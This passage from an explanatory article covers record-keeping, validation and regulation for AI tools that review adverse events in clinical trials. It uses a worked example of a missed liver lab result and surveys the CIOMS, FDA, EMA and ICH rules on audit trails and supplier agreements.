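| Reviewer's action and time | Did anyone see a flag, and what did they do? | Whether the system missed the event or a person dismissed it |
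| Change history | What changed, when, and who approved it? | When drift began, and which other participants it affected |

Suppose the records show that the final laboratory report arrived two days before the run. The search ranked it tenth, but the settings allowed only eight passages, so the model never received it. The raw output was "no liver event", and the medical monitor received neither a flag nor the result. The change history shows that a developer had cut the limit from 12 passages to 8 three weeks earlier to save money, and that nobody had rerun the test cases.

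The sponsor can now look for other participants whose results the system may have missed in the same way, which means anyone whose laboratory report ranked between ninth and twelfth since that date. If the system processed 2,000 files in that time and 70 had reports in that range, staff can start with those 70. Without the list of retrieved passages, staff would know only that the report contains the 190 result and the output omits it. They would probably blame the model, and might replace it while keeping the setting that caused the miss.

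If the report had been among the eight passages, even complete records would show only that the model received the value and left it out, not why. According to CIOMS, explanation methods offer plausible hypotheses about how a model worked, with no guarantee that they are correct.

Saving every input to the AI system creates a second copy of sensitive medical records. A sponsor can instead store a link to the exact version of each document, plus a hash, a short code calculated from the document's contents that changes if the contents change. This works only if the source system keeps old versions. If the laboratory overwrites a draft report with the final one, the sponsor can tell from the hash that the document changed, but not whether the draft gave the ALT as 109 or 190.

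### Four documents that people have to write

Software can save most of the seven records automatically, but people have to write down why they trusted the system, why they changed it and what they did when it failed.

A validation report gives the evidence that the system was good enough for its intended use. It should include the exact version tested, the test records and how the team chose them, the reference standard, the limits set in advance, the results for each site and type of event, the known weaknesses, any departures from the plan, and the name of the person who approved the system. CIOMS wants a record of the development experiments that affected how the organisation evaluated or deployed the system, but doesn't expect a step-by-step account of every experiment. The record would include a test that led the team to choose 12 passages, so a developer who later wanted to use eight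 could have looked up why the other four were included.

Each entry in a change log should give the old and new values, the reason, the person who approved the change, the time it took effect, the tests run beforehand and the way to reverse it. An entry that read "passages cut from 12 to 8; reason: cost; tests: none" might have made the approver reconsider. CIOMS advises tracking versions of the AI separately from the rest of the software, so that a new prompt doesn't go unnoticed in a routine release. It also suggests borrowing the predetermined change control plan from medical devices, in which the developer describes the intended changes, how to test them, and their likely benefits and risks before making any.

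A deviation record covers a failure or a departure from the plan. For participant 1042, it should state when and how staff discovered the miss, how long it delayed treatment, what happened to the participant, what the check of the other 70 files found, and whether any missed event should have gone to a regulator. It should also give the cause, the repair, the person responsible and the test that showed the repair worked. The record should separate what staff know from what they suspect. Staff know that the search lost the report, for example, but only suspect that the model would have flagged the ALT result if it had received the report.

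The supplier agreement determines whether the sponsor can get the information for the other three documents. A sponsor often buys a tool from a software vendor that in turn rents a language model from another company. A commentary by the law firm Crowell on the FDA's 2026 request for comments advises companies to treat suppliers' transparency and change control as regulatory issues, and says they may need enforceable rights on versions, monitoring, audits and incidents. For a safety tool, useful terms would include:

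- a dated model version, with advance notice of any change to the model, prompt, search or settings
- access to both the old and new versions during the notice period
- prompt reports of failures, including those first noticed by other customers
- access to the logs for as long as the sponsor has to keep its trial records, even if the vendor closes
- a right to audit the vendor, and help in answering an inspector's questions
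- the same duties for the vendor's own suppliers, where the vendor can obtain them

The notice period should be long enough to compare the old and new versions properly. Rerunning fixed test cases may take only hours, but running both versions side by side for a month, repairing the prompt and testing again could easily fill the three months that OpenAI gave users of GPT-4.1 mini. Six months would be a safer minimum.

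A sponsor can probably audit a specialist vendor, but a model supplier with thousands of customers is unlikely to open its training data to one drug company. The sponsor then has to rely more on its own test cases, which don't need the supplier's cooperation. It can't pass responsibility to the supplier, because CIOMS holds the organisation that owns and operates a system accountable for it.

### The CIOMS principles

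CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, the project's web page, gives the publication date of the drug-safety report as 4 December 2025. The group first met in May 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT. Its members came from regulators, companies and universities, and they expected detailed technical guidance to date quickly, so they agreed on seven principles instead:

- **Risk-based approach:** match the controls to the likelihood of an error and the harm it could do.
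- **Human oversight:** keep people in charge of how the organisation uses the system, and have them monitor and correct it.
- **Validity and robustness:** show that the system performs acceptably under realistic conditions.
- **Transparency:** disclose where the organisation uses AI, how it works and how well.
- **Data privacy:** protect personal data, including from language models that might help to re-identify patients.
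- **Fairness and equity:** check for groups that the system serves badly.
- **Governance and accountability:** name the people responsible at every stage.

The CIOMS report is advisory and covers the handling of reports about individual patients' adverse events, from both trials and ordinary use of a drug. Its scope includes tools that find or summarise adverse events for safety reporting, but may not include software that only compares sites' statistics. CIOMS gives clinical trial cases as an example of a high-risk context.

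CIOMS expects some human oversight of every system. If nobody checks the outputs in a major or supporting process, a risk assessment should justify that. The report's summary and its chapter on oversight define "human on the loop" differently. In the summary, it means that the machine produces a result and a person checks it. In the chapter, it means that a person can intervene in the system's design and monitors its operation, while "human in the loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision. A medical monitor who approves each flag would be on the loop by the summary's definition and in the loop by the chapter's. Because the label alone is ambiguous, a sponsor's records should state who checks which outputs and when.

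CIOMS suggests checking heavily at first and less as confidence grows. That is sensible only if somebody also samples the unflagged records.

On performance, the report recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance, testing on data that resemble the intended use, taking human performance into account, and looking at individual errors as well as averages. In its example, a tool removes patients' names from reports. If it leaves in a full name after "Mr", users may stop trusting it even if it removes nearly all the others. Leaving in "AF" is more forgivable, because the letters could be initials or stand for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Missing an ALT of 190 in a clearly labelled table would be like leaving in the full name.

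CIOMS also wants organisations to disclose which information AI produced, partly because that information could end up in the reference standard for the next system. If somebody copied the output "no liver event" for participant 1042 into a test set as if an expert had written it, a better system that flagged the ALT would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

The report's monitoring grid applies the seven principles to five phases: requirements, development, approval, a period of close observation after launch, and routine use. Every later change should receive the same scrutiny as the original system. During close observation, the team should be ready to add human checks if it finds a fault it can't repair quickly. A governance body reviews the system at set intervals, with measures in place to disable it.

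CIOMS wants governance to be independent of the business case for the system, but also advises including project managers or sponsors in the governance body to secure resources. Those people may have reasons to keep a faulty system running. One solution would be to let them attend meetings without a vote on whether to stop the system.

### Which rules are binding

The main American rule on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is binding and dates from 1997. It requires organisations to validate their systems and keep secure, time-stamped audit trails that show when somebody created, changed or deleted a record. Changes must not hide the earlier entry. If a medical monitor changes the grade of participant 1042's liver event from 3 to 2, an inspector must be able to see both grades.

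Part 11 applies to records that other FDA rules require, and those rules were not written to cover prompts or retrieved passages. A sponsor might therefore have a complete audit trail of the monitor's decisions but no record of the search that missed the ALT result.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors and investigators to keep a trial master file so that authorities can check how they ran the trial and whether its data are reliable. Sponsors and investigators must archive the file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. Few commercial language models are likely to remain available for that long, so a late inspection would depend entirely on saved outputs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also has an advisory guideline on computerised systems in trials, which took effect in 2023 and covers AI for tasks such as coding events.

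The international Good Clinical Practice guideline, ICH E6(R3), is advisory in the United States. In the EU, the regulation obliges sponsors to take appropriate account of it. Several of its provisions bear directly on traceability:

- The sponsor should keep a record of the important computerised systems in a trial, including each one's use, validation status and responsible person.
- Audit trails should show who entered or changed data, when and, where applicable, why. Nobody should switch them off.
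- Dates and times should be unambiguous. At 17:00 in Tokyo it is 03:00 in Boston in winter, so a log without time zones could show a monitor dismissing a flag before the system had raised it.
- Validation should reflect the system's purpose and the importance of its data, and should extend to later changes.
- The sponsor can transfer work to a service provider but keeps the ultimate responsibility.

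The EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles on 14 January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) defines AI as system-level technologies that generate or analyse evidence across a drug's life cycle, a definition that should cover many trial safety tools. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* (2026) lists the first four principles as human-centric design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use. Another principle covers data governance, including traceable documentation of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions. The search for participant 1042's laboratory report would be one such processing step. The principles are advisory, and Bleifer's *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* (2026) notes that they are not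 formal industry guidance but signal where future guidance may go.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, which would keep generative AI and language models out of critical manufacturing uses. The draft doesn't cover trial oversight, so it neither permits nor forbids using a language model to review adverse events.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties for permitted systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk, such as some AI-based medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) says most AI applications in the life cycle of medicines fall outside that class. CIOMS recommends assessing each case individually, with legal advice where appropriate. A tool that helps a sponsor's medical monitor sort records probably falls outside the class, but one that tells an investigator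 whether to stop a participant's treatment might count as a medical device. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, though a general commercial product may not qualify.

A tool outside the Act's high-risk class can still be dangerous. CIOMS notes that the EMA uses separate categories, "high patient risk" and "high regulatory impact", for AI in the life cycle of medicines. A system that could miss participant 1042's hepatitis seems to belong in the "high patient risk" category.

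| Text | Status | Relevance to a trial safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 11 | Binding | Validation and audit trails for required electronic records |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Binding | Trial master file, archived for at least 25 years |
| EU AI Act | Binding | High-risk duties depend on the tool's use |
| ICH E6(R3) | Advisory in the US; EU sponsors must take account of it | Data, systems and suppliers throughout the trial |
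| EMA guideline on computerised systems | Advisory | Electronic systems in trials, including AI |
| EMA–FDA principles | Advisory | AI that generates or analyses evidence |
| CIOMS report | Advisory | AI in drug-safety work |
| FDA seven-step framework | Draft | AI that supports regulatory decisions |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft of July 2025 | None directly; it covers manufacturing |

### The FDA's real-time trials

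In April 2026, the FDA announced two trials in which it would receive safety and efficacy signals while the trials were still running. One is AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and the other is Amgen's phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer (Clinical Research News, *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen*, 2026). Both use a platform from Paradigm Health. The platform takes data from electronic health records and other sources, applies FDA-defined criteria, and sends only the critical signals and data to the sponsor and the FDA.

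Sending signals from the platform to the FDA could shorten the time between a harm and the regulator's response, but it also makes the platform's own records more important. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, told Reuters that the agency was not seeking access to raw patient records. If the platform missed an ALT rise, the FDA would receive no signal and have no raw records in which to find the error. The FDA had already received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, but this doesn't show how many the platform missed. Clinical Research News describes the transferred data as traceable and auditable but gives no error rates.

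The FDA also asked for comments on a broader pilot of AI in early-phase trials. SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the US government's office for small-business interests, lists the measures the FDA asked about, which cover trial speed and efficiency, decision quality, participant safety, data reliability, the AI's performance and trustworthiness, qualitative outcomes and comparative evaluation. These measures could conflict, because a system that stopped sending sites queries about doubtful laboratory values would make a trial faster but its data less reliable.

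Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that almost 240 responses about the pilot had arrived by July 2026. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, couldn't tell whether the main aim was real-time trials or wider use of AI. It also asked whether "real-time data" meant raw health records, uncleaned trial data, or data that the sponsor had checked and released. The distinction matters for traceability. If the FDA received participant 1042's ALT as 109 on Tuesday and a corrected 190 on Friday, an inspector would need both versions to understand a decision made on Wednesday. The group also asked how sponsors should keep AI systems reproducible and auditable, and how much they would have to document.

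PhRMA, a trade group for large drug companies, asked the FDA to hold its own AI tools to the standards it expects of industry, including documented assessment, change control and human review before an output influences a decision. This seems fair because an error in the agency's summary could affect a trial as much as an error in the sponsor's.

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which regulatory gap the pilot was meant to close and doubted that three to six months was long enough for meaningful results. Early-phase trials are small, which strengthens that doubt. If 5% of 60 participants had a liver event, the pilot would have three events to test the system on. A system that found all three could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 37%.

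The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July and finish choosing participants in August. Walsh and Makary have since left the agency, so it is now up to new leaders to answer respondents' questions about the pilot's aims.

### How much to record for a low-risk tool

Heavy documentation has drawbacks. Crowell warns that the FDA's expectations could lead to "box-checking" governance that is expensive but does little to reduce risk, and says the extra work would be especially hard for small companies. A sponsor that needed a full validation report for a tool that summarises meeting minutes might reasonably give up on the tool. Staff might then paste the minutes into a public chatbot, leaving the sponsor with no record.

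CIOMS, ICH E6(R3) and the EMA–FDA principles all support scaling sponsors' duties to the risk. This works best if sponsors distinguish between records that software saves and records that people write. If the system saves 50 kilobytes for each of 10,000 notes a month, the log will grow by about 6 gigabytes a year, which costs little to store. But if reviewers spend ten minutes explaining their decision on each of 585 monthly flags, they will need about 98 hours a month. If they do so only for the 60 most serious flags, they will need 10 hours.

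A note of the tool and its version may be enough for the minutes. A system that flags adverse events should automatically save all seven records, with written reasons for decisions on severe events. The same applies to a summary that a medical monitor reads instead of the source record.

A tool's risk can change with how people use it, even if the tool stays the same. A sponsor may introduce a summariser as a convenience for monitors who also read the full record. If they gradually stop opening the record, the summariser becomes their only source, although it is still classified as low-risk. The sponsor should log how often monitors open the source records and reclassify the tool if they start doing so less often. It should also save the summariser's inputs and outputs from the start, because it can't recreate them for the weeks before anyone noticed the change.
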